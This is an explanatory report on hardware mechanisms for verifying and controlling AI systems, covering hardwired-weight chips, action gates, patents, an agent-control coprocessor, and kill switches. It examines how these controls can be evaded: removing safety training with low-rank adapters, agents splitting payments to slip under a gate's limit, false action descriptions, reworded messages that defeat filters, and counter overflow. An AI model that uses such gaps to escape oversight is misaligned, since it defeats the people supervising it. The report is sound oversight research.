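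Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore avoid proving things about large neural networks directly. They suggest using AI to work out what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Engineers have verified substantial ordinary programs, including the core of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code and originally needed a proof of about 200,000 lines. However, seL4's designers could say precisely what a kernel should do, and nobody has yet turned a large language model into readable code.

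Another approach is to verify an AI's outputs, regardless of how the network produced them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of how the outputs affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the outputs meet the specification according to the model. For instance, an AI that controls a power station could submit each plan with a proof that the temperature will stay within its limits. A separate program would check the proof and reject the plan if the proof failed.

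Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs concern a model of the world and can guarantee nothing about the world itself. To support the operator's promise, the world model would have to predict how a piece of advice changes what people do and how those actions affect human bodies, and nobody can model either well enough. Advocates of guaranteed safety reply that a certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty, and that the world model can assume the worst about anything unknown. This reply is convincing for a power station, where engineers know the physics, but for a general chatbot, assuming the worst would rule out nearly every useful answer, because almost any technical information could contribute to some harm.

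The proof also assumes that the chip computes what its design specifies. A Rowhammer attack could make a program misbehave on a vulnerable machine even if the program's proof is perfect. A complete guarantee would have to cover the hardware, its protection against tampering and its surroundings, and each needs its own assumptions.

Some evidence supports the advocates' view that finding proofs could take less work. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck over two months with an AI coding assistant, and the tool came second in the 2026 competition and received no penalties in the main track. AI can evidently help build good verification tools, so proofs may become easier to find, but that wouldn't make it easier to say what counts as harm.

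Dalrymple's more immediate proposals for hardware are more modest. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple list seven uses for a guarantee processor, including confirming that a model passed an evaluation, that its developer applied safety training, or that the training data left out biological-weapons material. These are claims about how a model was made and tested, and none of the seven uses proves what the model will do.

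### Weights built into the circuit

On an ordinary accelerator, the weights are data in memory, and the operator can replace them in seconds. A chip maker can instead build the weights into the circuit. The Canadian company Taalas did this with the HC1, which it presented in February 2026. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024. Its attraction is speed, since the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from separate memory. Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user.

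Nobody can change the built-in weights with software, which makes these chips attractive to a verifier. Eclypsium's attack, which altered a model's weights in memory, would not work on them. Changing the model requires a new chip, which takes about two months, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). An operator with only these chips also could not secretly train a new model, which makes the chips potentially useful for a treaty. An inspector would still have to confirm that the chip contains the approved weights. One way is to run the same prompts through the chip and a trusted copy of the approved model and compare the outputs.

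However, the HC1's function is not completely fixed. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) quotes Taalas as supporting fine-tuning through low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a matrix of weights *W* in place and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If the weight matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter has one matrix with 16 columns and another with 16 rows, so it contains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that the chip has some rewritable memory for fine-tuned weights.

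In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues used small additions called low-rank adapters to remove most of the safety training from Llama 2 chat models for less than $200. A regulator would therefore need either a measurement of the HC1's adapter memory or a version of the chip without that memory. The operator can also change the system prompt.

Test results for the original Llama 3.1 8B don't carry over to the chip either. To fit the model into the circuit, Taalas reduced the weights to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. It calls the result "aggressively quantized" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and The Kaitchup finds a clear loss of quality. The regulator would have to test the version that runs on the chip.

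If a regulator tests a chip that has fixed weights and no adapters, the test will still describe the chip a year later, because the same input always goes through the same function. But if someone discovers a prompt that defeats the model's safety training, it will work on every such chip until the owners replace them. The operator could add a filter in software, but the filter would not have the protection that the fixed weights have. On an ordinary accelerator, the operator could install a corrected model the same day.

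Gloria Z doubts that chips with fixed weights can meet the industry's needs, because the leading models change often and demand for each one varies. Scale is also a problem, since a 400-billion-parameter model would take about 50 chips at the HC1's density. Still, there is commercial interest. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and has since completed the purchase for up to $2.9 billion. Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities* reports that AMD plans to combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. A server with both could run the approved model on the fixed chips and any other model on the GPUs, so an inspector would have to account for both.

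### Gates between a model and its actions

A different approach puts a separate circuit between the model and the equipment it controls. The circuit checks each command against a rule and either lets it through or blocks it. The model may output anything, and its size doesn't matter, because this approach doesn't require proving anything about the model.

This works best when the rule limits a physical quantity. Gloria Z gives the example of a robot that can exert only enough force to lift 5 kilograms, which makes injuries unlikely even if its safety training fails. The force of an electric motor depends on its current, so the limit can be a simple circuit. Suppose the motor produces 0.1 newton-metres of torque per ampere, gears multiply this by 50, and the arm is half a metre long. Ignoring friction and the weight of the arm, the force at its end is

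0.1 × 50 / 0.5 = 10 newtons per ampere

Lifting 5 kilograms takes about 49 newtons, so a circuit that cuts the power at 4.9 amperes enforces the limit. The circuit has one measured input and one threshold, and an engineer can check it completely.

Limits on data can work the same way. A 400-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes up 6.4 × 10^12 bits. If the only cable out of the building carries a million bits a second, copying the weights out would take 74 days. Gloria Z points out that a cable's capacity limits how much data can leave even when every security procedure fails. But this limit doesn't stop dangerous text, because the same cable carries about 125,000 characters a second, and instructions for a weapon could leave in less than a second.

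"Do not deceive" has no comparable measurement. If an agent reports that a valve is closed, the report contains the same bits whether the valve is open or closed, so a circuit that receives only the report cannot detect a lie. A sensor on the valve would let the circuit check this statement, but other statements would need other sensors, and many concern things that no sensor measures, such as a person's intentions. A true statement can also deceive by omission. To enforce the rule in general, the gate would have to understand the situation at least as well as the listener, which would make it another AI model with unproven behaviour.

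BRIK64's *BPU* shows what a gate might look like as a product, though it is only a concept with prototype software. The processor would receive an "action descriptor", a summary of the AI's proposed action, and return ALLOW or BLOCK. BRIK64's examples suit a gate and include speed limits for a warehouse robot near people, a maximum altitude for a drone, and force limits for a surgical arm.

BRIK64 also promises formal certification, which it defines as every possible input to a rule leading to exactly one of the two answers. A rule that always answers ALLOW meets this definition. Certification therefore shows that the gate will always decide, but the quality of its decisions depends on whoever wrote the rule. The design also allows new rules to be loaded while the machine is running, so the claim that no software can override the gate holds only if nobody untrustworthy can approve an update.

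A gate checks a description of an action, encoded in bits, and something has to produce that description. For the motor, a current sensor produces it directly. For an AI agent on a computer, the description might be "run the file update.sh", which doesn't show what the file does. If ordinary software on the host writes the description, an attacker who controls that software can describe a forbidden action as a permitted one. BRIK64 explicitly excludes a compromised host operating system from the attacks its gate withstands.

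The description can also be accurate but too narrow. If a gate blocks payments above $500, an agent can make 20 payments of $499 and spend $9,980. The gate then needs a running total and a record of which accounts belong together. Each fix makes the circuit larger and harder to check.

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that a mechanism of this kind must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse completely. Small circuits do well on size, but it is much harder to make them check every access in a data centre, which requires closing every other path.

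BRIK64 would put its gate on the PCIe connection between the accelerator and the rest of the machine. In an ordinary language-model service, mostly tokens and bookkeeping data cross that connection. Software on the host turns the tokens into commands after they have passed the gate. If NVIDIA's confidential mode is on, the data is also encrypted, so the gate could not read it without the keys. Traffic between GPUs over NVLink does not use the PCIe connection.

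A gate is therefore more useful where the action takes effect, such as at the motor, the valve or the bank's payment system, because there it can block a command no matter which computer sent it. For the same reason, gates offer little protection against the misuse that worries the regulator. The chatbot only sends text, and no circuit in the data centre can stop a person from acting on that text in a laboratory.

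Each approach can support a claim about behaviour, provided the claim is narrow enough.

| Approach | A claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof about a network | This classifier gives the same answer for every input in this region | Inputs outside the region, rounding on the real chip, and whether the specification captures what people care about |
| Proof checked before a program or plan runs | This plan keeps the temperature below its limit, if the model of the power station is right | Errors in the model of the world, and goals that nobody can state mathematically |
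| Weights fixed in the circuit, without adapters | This chip applies the same function today as when the regulator tested it | Whether the function is safe, and what other chips are running |
| Gate on a measured quantity | This motor never exerts more than 49 newtons | Harm within the limit, and any route around the gate |
| Gate on an action's description | The gate blocks every command whose description breaks the rule | False or incomplete descriptions, and harm that depends on meaning |

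## What a patent on AI verification hardware establishes

Inventors have filed patent applications on many of these mechanisms, including attested model tests, signed accuracy scores and run-time checks on a network's neurons. A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. To get one in the United States, an applicant must show that the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and must describe it well enough for others to make it, but doesn't need to have built it. A company can therefore cite a patent or application as a sign that its hardware can verify a model even if nobody has built the invention it describes.

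### Applications, grants and claims

A patent has a description, usually with drawings, and a set of numbered claims. In computing patents, most drawings are block diagrams and flowcharts, and a box labelled "attestation module" may stand for a circuit or a program. The claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. A patent may describe tamper-proof chips at length while its claims cover any ordinary processor.

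An application is only a request for a patent. Patent offices usually publish it 18 months after filing, whether or not anyone has examined it. The examiner compares the claims with earlier work, and the applicant often narrows them in response, so the granted claims can differ from those in the published application. A US publication number ending in A1 normally belongs to an application, and one ending in B1 or B2 normally belongs to a granted patent.

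News reports often confuse patent applications with granted patents. The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI* is about an application, as the article itself states. That application, Intel's *Methods and Apparatus to Verify the Integrity of a Model*, describes a proposal to record a model's outputs on selected inputs before deployment. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would later run the model on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Intel does hold a granted patent in this area, *Integrity verification of pre-compiled artificial intelligence model blobs using model signatures* (Nimmagadda, Vidiyala and Shanmugam, 2024), which was granted three years after filing.

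### Why nobody needs a working device

Section 112(a) of US patent law requires a description that would enable a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention, a requirement called enablement. According to *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual for examiners, the applicant doesn't need a "perfected, commercially viable embodiment" unless the claim calls for one. The manual cites *Gould v. Quigg*, a laser case in which the court held that an application could not be rejected solely because nobody had built a light amplifier by the filing date.

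A patent can require some experimentation by the reader, as long as it isn't excessive. To judge this, examiners weigh eight factors, including the breadth of the claims, the predictability of the field, the guidance in the description and the existence of working examples. They should never reject a claim for lack of enablement only because there is no evidence that the invention works. Examiners work from documents and do not build or test devices. They can ask for evidence if a claim seems incredible, and perpetual-motion machines are the usual case in which the office asks for a working model.

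In patent law, an invention can be "reduced to practice" without being built. Actual reduction to practice requires the inventor to make something that has every element of the claim and test it enough to show that it works for its purpose. But the USPTO manual also recognises constructive reduction to practice, which happens when the inventor files an adequate application. The distinction used to help decide which of two rival inventors came first, but it matters much less for applications filed since March 2013, when the United States began giving priority to the first inventor to file.

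An untested design can be cited as prior art against later patent applicants. Under the USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required*, examiners presume that an earlier publication describes something that works until the applicant shows otherwise. Citations in later patents are therefore poor evidence that anyone has built the cited design.

The enablement rule can still invalidate very broad claims. In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against two patents on antibodies that lower cholesterol, holding that "the more one claims, the more one must enable". Amgen had identified 26 antibodies by their amino-acid sequences but claimed every antibody that binds to certain parts of a particular protein and blocks its action. Sanofi argued that the claims potentially covered millions more. Amgen had described two methods for finding the others, but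 the Court considered them little more than research assignments.

The same rule would apply to a claim for "a circuit that blocks harmful outputs". The claim would cover every such circuit, so the description would have to teach engineers how to make them all, and nobody can yet specify harm. But an examiner might miss the problem, and most patents are never challenged in court. Amgen obtained its two patents in 2014, and the litigation over them ended only in 2023, after two lower courts had also sided with Sanofi.

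### Predicted results

A patent's description can legally include examples that nobody has carried out. Patent lawyers call these prophetic examples, while working examples report work that somebody did. The USPTO tells applicants to write prophetic examples in the present or future tense and to keep the past tense for real results. It repeated this in a July 2021 notice, which JD Supra, a legal news site, describes as linking enablement to the applicant's duty of disclosure.

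Janet Freilich, a law professor, estimated in *Prophetic Patents* (2019) that at least 17% of the examples in US chemistry and biology patents were prophetic, meaning that their results were predicted. In *Science Fiction* (2019), Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette looked at 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and were cited in scientific publications. In 99 cases, the citation didn't make clear that the results were predictions. These figures don't cover chip patents, whose examples are more often diagrams than experiments. The tense is still a useful clue, since "the circuit responds in one cycle" may be a prediction, while "the circuit responded in one cycle" should describe a test.

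### Claims that name a result

An applicant can write "attestation means" in a claim instead of naming a circuit. Under section 112(f), the claim then covers only the structure that the description gives for attestation, plus equivalents.

Claim 8 of Intel's application for attesting an AI model includes "training means" and "attestation means". In the patent office's letter to Intel, which Prosecution Insights reproduces as *Methods and Apparatus for Attestation of an Artificial Intelligence Model*, the examiner found the structure for these terms in three paragraphs of the description. One of those paragraphs allows every block to be hardware, software, firmware or any combination, and lists analogue circuits, programmable processors and GPUs among the options. An engineer would learn what each block is for but not which circuit to build.

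Other claims state a benefit as if it followed automatically from the steps described. In *Method and system for signing an artificial intelligence watermark using a query*, an accelerator extracts a hidden mark from a model, signs it and sends it to the host machine. The claim states that the accelerator does this faster than the host would, but gives no speed figures. It also states that the host can verify the model is authentic "because the watermark-enabled kernel is trusted", which is an assumption a verifier would want to check. US courts often give no weight to a clause that only states the intended result of the other steps.

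The European Patent Office (EPO) can treat such a clause more strictly. The European Patent Convention also requires a description that a skilled person could carry out, but not a built device. If a claim includes a technical effect that a skilled person cannot achieve from the description, the disclosure is insufficient. If the effect appears only in the description, as the reason the invention is an advance, failure to achieve it can instead make the invention obvious. An opponent can raise either objection within nine months of the grant. The EPO still relies on documents and the parties' evidence, and does not run its own tests.

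### Intel's claim, element by element

Claim 1 of the same Intel application covers a device that checks a model by training one itself. The table is based on the amended version of the claim in the examiner's letter.

| Element of the claim | What it specifies | What it leaves to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, instructions and at least one processor | An ordinary computer is enough | The type of chip, and any protection from the machine's operator |
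| Store training data and training results from a server | Both come from the same server | How the device knows that the server is honest and the data unaltered |
| Train a model on the data while disconnected from the server | The device repeats the training offline | The size of the model, the time allowed and the order of the arithmetic |
| Compare the local results with the server's | A comparison takes place | Which results to compare |
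| Decide whether attestation passes | The decision depends on the comparison | How large a difference to accept |
| Discard the model if attestation fails | A failed check has a consequence | How to stop someone from skipping this step |

Two dependent claims fill some of the gaps by adding detail to claim 1. Claim 2 specifies comparing the models' weights, and claim 3 specifies that the device imitates the state of the server during training. Neither gives a tolerance for rounding differences, which is the hardest part to choose.

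"Attestation" also means something different here than it does for an H100. Claim 1 requires no fused key, certificate or signature, and the device doesn't have to report to anyone. The device might confirm that the server's results follow from the server's data, but it would give a regulator elsewhere no evidence. The method is closer to proof-of-learning, except that the device repeats the whole training run, which would be practical only for fairly small models.

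The claim contains no evidence that the device works, which is normal for a claim. The passages the examiner quotes from the description list functional blocks and possible ways to build them, but no test results. As of May 2026 the application stood rejected, although Intel could still amend it or argue against the rejection. The examiner considered the comparison and the pass-or-fail decision to be mental steps that the claim merely assigns to a generic computer. Other objections concerned obviousness, the drawings and the wording, and none of the main objections was that the device wouldn't work.

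The wording has also changed since the first filing. The abstract in the EPO's record of the European application (2024) describes "golden" training data and results, meaning a trusted reference set. The amended US claim 1 drops "golden" and adds the requirement to train while disconnected. Whether the application is evidence of a particular feature therefore depends on the version cited.

A second Intel application has a similar gap. It claims an apparatus that gives a model an attestation score based on scores from two other machines, and blocks the model from being shared if its score is below a threshold. In a final rejection, copied in Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Apparatus to Verify Trained Models in an Edge Environment*, the examiner objected that the claim doesn't explain how the machines determine the score. The examiner was considering whether the claim covered more than an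 abstract idea, but an engineer would have the same question. The claim links the score to the model's "security level" without defining either in measurable terms.

A research paper can provide much better evidence than a patent on the same idea. The patent application *Artificial intelligence model accuracy validation* covers a signed statement of a model's accuracy, based on a trusted third party's software and a set of test data. Laminator, the enclave prototype described earlier, produces much the same kind of statement, and its designers published its running times on named models. Those timings would be just as informative if nobody had applied for a patent, because a granted patent would only settle who may sell the idea.

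### Testing a coprocessor's published figures

Matias Chenu Melchior of Al Ain University has published a design for a coprocessor that would control AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions. The design is on Zenodo, a public repository that gives each deposit a permanent identifier but doesn't check whether designs work. The design's abstract mentions no patent or patent application. Publishing a design this way generally leaves the inventor a year to apply for a US patent and rules out a later European one.

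The coprocessor would have five parts. One checks each action against numerical limits, one counts the resources an agent uses, and one searches its messages for prohibited patterns. A kill switch stops the agent, and a "deadman's switch" stops it if periodic cryptographic proofs fail to arrive. Chenu Melchior gives these specifications:

- validation of an action in under 5 nanoseconds at 200 MHz
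- up to 16,384 agents at once
- 10,000 prohibited patterns
- termination in under 1 microsecond
- timeouts from 100 milliseconds to 60 seconds

At 200 MHz, a clock cycle lasts

1 / 200,000,000 = 5 nanoseconds

so validation has to finish within one cycle. This is realistic for the part that checks limits, since comparing a number with a maximum takes a modern circuit well under 5 nanoseconds. In the abstract, the single-cycle claim belongs to that part and the 10,000 patterns to the message filter. But the list of specifications invites readers to combine them, as if the chip could check an action against every pattern in 5 nanoseconds.

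Suppose each pattern is 32 bytes, or 256 bits, long. The patterns then take up

10,000 × 256 = 2.56 million bits

or 320 kilobytes. To compare them all at once, the chip could use content-addressable memory, in which every cell both stores a bit and compares it with an incoming one. At about ten transistors a cell, that takes 26 million transistors, or 0.03% of the number in an H100.

The wiring is more demanding because each of the 256 incoming bits has to reach 10,000 places, which makes 2.56 million connections. If each amplifier drives four others, the signal passes through seven stages. The chip then needs one stage to compare the bits, eight to combine the 256 results for each pattern, and 14 to combine the results from all 10,000 patterns. That is 30 stages in 5 nanoseconds, or 0.17 nanoseconds each. A modern logic gate can switch several times faster than that, so the timing looks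 possible if the wires are short enough.

However, this checks only one 32-byte stretch of text, and a prohibited phrase can begin anywhere. A 1,024-byte message has 993 possible starting positions. Checking them all in one cycle with separate copies of the memory would take about 25 billion transistors, nearly a third of the number in an H100. The message would also have to arrive before it could be checked, which would take 16 nanoseconds over the H100's PCIe link at 64 gigabytes a second in each direction.

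Chenu Melchior proposes a different method for the filter, a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA combines all the patterns into one table. It keeps track of its current state and uses each new byte to look up the next one, so it doesn't need thousands of parallel comparisons. With 10,000 patterns of 32 bytes, the table could have up to 320,001 states, each with 256 possible next states of 19 bits:

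320,001 × 256 × 19 ≈ 1.56 billion bits ≈ 195 megabytes

That is nearly four times the H100's 50-megabyte level-2 cache. Designers can compress such tables considerably, but a lookup in a large memory may still take more than 5 nanoseconds, and the filter can't process the next byte of a message until the lookup finishes.

| Design | Storage or circuits | Time for a 1,024-byte message |
|---|---|---|
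| All patterns, all positions at once | About 25 billion transistors | One cycle, after the message has arrived |
| All patterns, one position per cycle | About 26 million transistors | About 5 microseconds |
| DFA, one byte per cycle | Up to 195 megabytes before compression | About 5.1 microseconds, if each lookup takes one cycle |

A few microseconds would be fast enough for most agents, though that is about a thousand times the headline figure. The filter could still miss a prohibited message that the agent had reworded or encoded, because it matches strings and cannot judge meaning.

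If all 16,384 agents submitted an action at once and the chip checked one per cycle, the last would wait 82 microseconds. If the deadman's switch required a proof from every agent every 100 milliseconds, the chip would receive 163,840 proofs a second and have 1,220 cycles to check each one. A small circuit can check a code based on a shared secret key in that time, but checking a public-key signature usually takes much longer. The abstract doesn't specify the type of proof, so a reader can't tell how much circuitry the switch would need.

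The figures look like design parameters. Five nanoseconds is exactly the clock period, 16,384 is the number of agents a 14-bit label can distinguish, and the timeouts are settings. The abstract mentions no simulation, reprogrammable chip or manufactured device. A measured delay would normally be reported with the name of the hardware, the test load and some variation between runs. Until measurements appear, the figures are best treated as targets.

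### Questions to ask of any such document

- **What is its legal status?** It may be a granted patent, a pending or rejected application, or a paper with no legal force. Patent offices' public registers show which, and whether a granted patent has lapsed.
- **Which claim covers the feature, and does it require hardware?** If the claim allows software, a product could fall within it without any of the protection that a separate circuit offers.
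- **Which words name a result without a way to achieve it?** "Trusted", "attestation passes" and "harmful" all need a definition or a test before an engineer can build anything.
- **Where does each number come from?** A calculation shows what a design aims for. A simulation tests the design under assumed conditions, and a measurement tests a physical device.
- **What would one full operation take?** For the coprocessor, that means the time to receive a whole message, search it and act on the result, with other agents waiting.
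- **Who supplies the circuit's inputs?** If the machine's operator can falsify them, even a perfect circuit can approve a forbidden action.
- **Has anyone outside the project repeated the test?** They would need the circuit's design files or a working device, and a patent doesn't oblige its owner to provide either.

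## From a written design to a deployed chip

Chenu Melchior's coprocessor, like most of the circuits researchers have proposed for verifying AI, exists only as a description. Turning a description into chips in a data centre takes about a dozen stages, and an outsider can ask for different evidence at each one.

Engineers decide what the circuit must do and which adversaries it must resist. They then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how a digital circuit behaves in each clock cycle. They test the code in simulation and on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip they can rewire with software. Design software turns the code into a network of logic gates, a step called synthesis, and then into a physical layout. At tape-out, the engineers release the finished layout to a foundry, the factory that makes the chip. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils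 used to print each layer of the chip.

| Stage | What it produces | What typically goes wrong | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and specification | A list of adversaries and a precise statement of the circuit's job | The statement is ambiguous or trusts the machine's owner | A published specification that outsiders have reviewed |
| Architecture | A plan of the chip's parts and connections | A route around the circuit | A map of every path to the protected operation |
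| RTL | Code for the circuit | Logic errors | The code, with its reviews and history |
| Simulation and formal checks | Test results and proofs | Rare states escape the tests, or nobody wrote the right property | Tests and proofs that others can rerun |
| FPGA prototype | A slow working copy | Timing and physical weaknesses differ from the final chip's | Recorded runs of real workloads |
| Synthesis and layout | Gates, then the shapes in each layer | Signals arrive late, or the software deletes a protective circuit | Timing reports and a comparison of the gates with the RTL |
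| Tape-out | The final layout file, then masks | An undetected bug, or the wrong version of the file | A signed hash of the file the foundry received |
| Testing of first silicon | Sample chips and a list of faults | Faults that only new masks can fix | Measurements that name the chip revision |
| Key provisioning | Chips with unique keys and certificates | Copied keys, or certificates for chips that don't exist | Witnessed records that match the number of chips made |
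| Firmware | Signed start-up code and updates | Flaws, and old versions that an owner can reinstall | Source code from which outsiders can rebuild the same files |
| Security evaluation | A laboratory's report | The laboratory assumes a weaker adversary | A report that names the chip revision, the firmware and the attacks tried |
| Volume deployment | Chips in data centres | Older chips without the circuit stay in use | A register of chips, checked by inspection |

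### Designing a meter

The specification for a meter might require it to count an accelerator's operations, keep its total when the power goes off, and sign the total when an inspector asks. The specification also has to define what counts as an operation, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit multiplications a second as 16-bit ones. And it has to name the owner as a possible adversary. Otherwise an engineer might reasonably let the owner's software reset the total to make debugging easier.

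The architects then need somewhere to keep the total. Flash memory holds data without power, but a typical flash cell wears out after about 100,000 writes. A meter that saved its total to the same cell every second would wear it out in about 28 hours. Saving once an hour would solve that, but an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and erase that work from the count. The meter has to spread its writes over many cells, or store enough charge to save the total as the power fails.

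Suppose the RTL code keeps the total in 64 bits. The largest number that fits is 2^64 − 1, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and one more operation returns the total to zero. At 10^15 operations a second, this happens after

2^64 / 10^15 ≈ 18,447 seconds

or just over five hours. An operator could train a model for months and the meter would never report more than five hours of work. With 80 bits, the total would take 38 years to overflow.

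An ordinary simulation would probably miss this bug. Five hours on a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz is about 28 trillion clock cycles, and software that simulates a large chip at 1,000 cycles a second would need almost 900 years to simulate that many. FPGA systems are much faster, as the trillion-cycle runs by Siemens (2026) and NVIDIA showed, but even ten trillion cycles amount to less than two hours of running time on the finished chip.

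A formal check can find the bug at once. An engineer specifies that the total must never decrease, and a tool searches for a state that violates this property. The tool can begin with a total of 2^64 − 1 and show that the next operation produces zero. However, it checks only the properties that engineers specify. If nobody specified that the meter must count work done during a restart, the tool will not detect a failure to count it.

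In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues add that security checks on RTL code scale poorly and generally can't cover combinations of attacks. One formal method they describe tests a design's resistance to deliberate faults, but it needs a description of how the attacker causes them, so its results may be wrong if the attacker uses a new technique.

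### Layout, tape-out and first silicon

Synthesis software can remove a protection while making a circuit smaller. A designer might check each signature in two identical circuits, so that one voltage glitch at the wrong moment can't defeat both checks. The software may treat the second circuit as redundant and delete it, unless the designer marks it as necessary. The usual check that the gates match the RTL would still pass, because the two versions behave identically when nobody is attacking them.

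After tape-out, correcting the circuit generally requires new masks and another production run, which engineers call a respin. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group survey the industry every two years. According to Siemens' training site, Verification Academy, only 5% of participants working on custom chips in the 2026 study reported first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Checking the design took an average of 49% of project time.

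Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that most projects were also behind schedule, though its summary gives no figure. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75% of projects in the 2024 study were behind schedule, up from about two-thirds historically.

Only 320 of the 604 participants worked on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. The margin of error for a random sample of 320 is roughly 2.4 percentage points, too small to explain the fall from 14.4%. Comparisons with earlier years, when first-silicon success was around 30%, are weaker. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the study changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so results from before and after the change don't measure quite the same population.

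The study doesn't explain the decline. Harry Foster, its author, writes in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that logic errors remain a major reason for respins, alongside problems with firmware, security, power and timing. He thinks the interactions between parts have multiplied. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail when its parts run together, even if every block is correct and every formal property passes. Siemens sells tools for this problem, so it benefits if customers are alarmed by it. AI tools haven't reversed the trend so far. Although 82.8% of participants used them beyond pilot projects, only 9% had integrated them broadly.

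A plan for a verification chip should therefore allow for at least one respin, and newcomers to chip design may need more. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in first-silicon success in the 2024 study was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as large cloud providers. A regulator or treaty body that commissioned a chip would have even less experience.

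Established designers can also lose years at this stage. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) reports that Intel began testing its Ice Lake server chip in late 2018, needed many respins, and launched it in April 2021. Intel first powered on its successor, Sapphire Rapids, in June 2020 and was still revising the masks two years later.

Cost estimates are much less reliable. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated that designing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Software accounts for about $314 million of that and verification for about $154 million. But TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that the estimate assumes a company with no earlier designs to reuse. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will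 That Chip Cost* questions a similar IBS figure from 2018, $542.2 million for a 5-nanometre chip, arguing that only two or three such chips would be in production if it were true.

A verification circuit could cost far less than $725 million. A meter inside NVIDIA's next accelerator would share the cost of a chip NVIDIA is designing anyway, and a separate guarantee processor could use an older, cheaper manufacturing process. Delay would hurt NVIDIA more than the expense if a fault in the meter forced a respin of the whole accelerator.

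### Keys, firmware and outside evaluation

A working chip can't attest to anything until it has a key and a certificate. The maker should issue exactly one certificate for each working chip. If the factory produced 10,000 working chips and the maker issued 10,001 certificates, somebody may hold a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. An inspector could check for this by counting chips and certificates at the factory, but counting wouldn't reveal whether anybody had copied a key. The maker also has to disable the test ports that its engineers used to look inside the chip, because an owner could use them to read the key.

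Some design choices cannot be changed after manufacture, such as the start-up code that left AMD unable to repair its Milan processors. Ansari adds that if researchers break a cryptographic method built into hardware, the owner has to replace the chip. Firmware updates can fix many other problems, but each update changes the software that evaluators examined, so their report applies fully only to the old version.

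Evaluators testing real chips can run them at full speed, measure power use or disturb the clock, but they see much less of what happens inside than in simulation. Islam and colleagues note that the industry mainly relies on penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, and that the results depend heavily on their skill. There is no standard set of security tests for AI accelerators. Most research has looked at GPUs, and Islam and colleagues found little on TPUs or on newer chips designed for language models.

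### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source projects show how long a root of trust takes to develop. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend both as starting points for a guarantee processor. Google and its partners announced one of them, a small security chip called OpenTitan, in November 2019. The non-profit lowRISC runs the project, and Google and the other members contributed money and engineers. They froze the RTL code for the first test chips in 2023 and announced working silicon in February 2024. A year later, Google announced that the chip maker Nuvoton had begun manufacturing the production version, which it had developed for Chromebook laptops. Production of a chip far simpler than an accelerator therefore started more than five years after the project was announced.

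AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in October 2022 and developed it largely with their own engineers. Caliptra is a block that a chip maker builds into a larger processor, so it has no tape-out of its own. Version 1.0 of the code appeared in 2024. Each company must then connect the block to its processor and take the combined design through layout, tape-out and testing. The date of the first product depends on their schedules, and the public code doesn't show which processors on sale contain the block.

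Both projects publish their RTL code, but an outsider can't see everything that goes into a finished chip. OpenTitan's production chip includes proprietary memory and analogue circuits, and foundries normally keep the details of their processes confidential. The company that adopts the Caliptra block supplies the memory, the fuses and the source of random numbers, and the rest of the processor is usually closed. A reader of the open code can confirm how Caliptra uses a random number, for example, but not whether the number is random.

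### An off-switch in RTL

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, takes a verification circuit further than most proposals do. The circuit monitors data moving from a GPU's cache to memory. When it detects a 64-byte message with the right authentication code, it disables or slows the GPU. It uses a counter to reject old messages. Forzani wrote the circuit in RTL code for two small open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepts genuine messages and rejects repeated ones.

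The thesis gives two figures for the cryptographic module. It adds less than one part per million to a GPU's area, and it takes about 1,376 clock cycles to check a message. At 1.5 gigahertz that is

1,376 / 1,500,000,000 ≈ 0.9 microseconds

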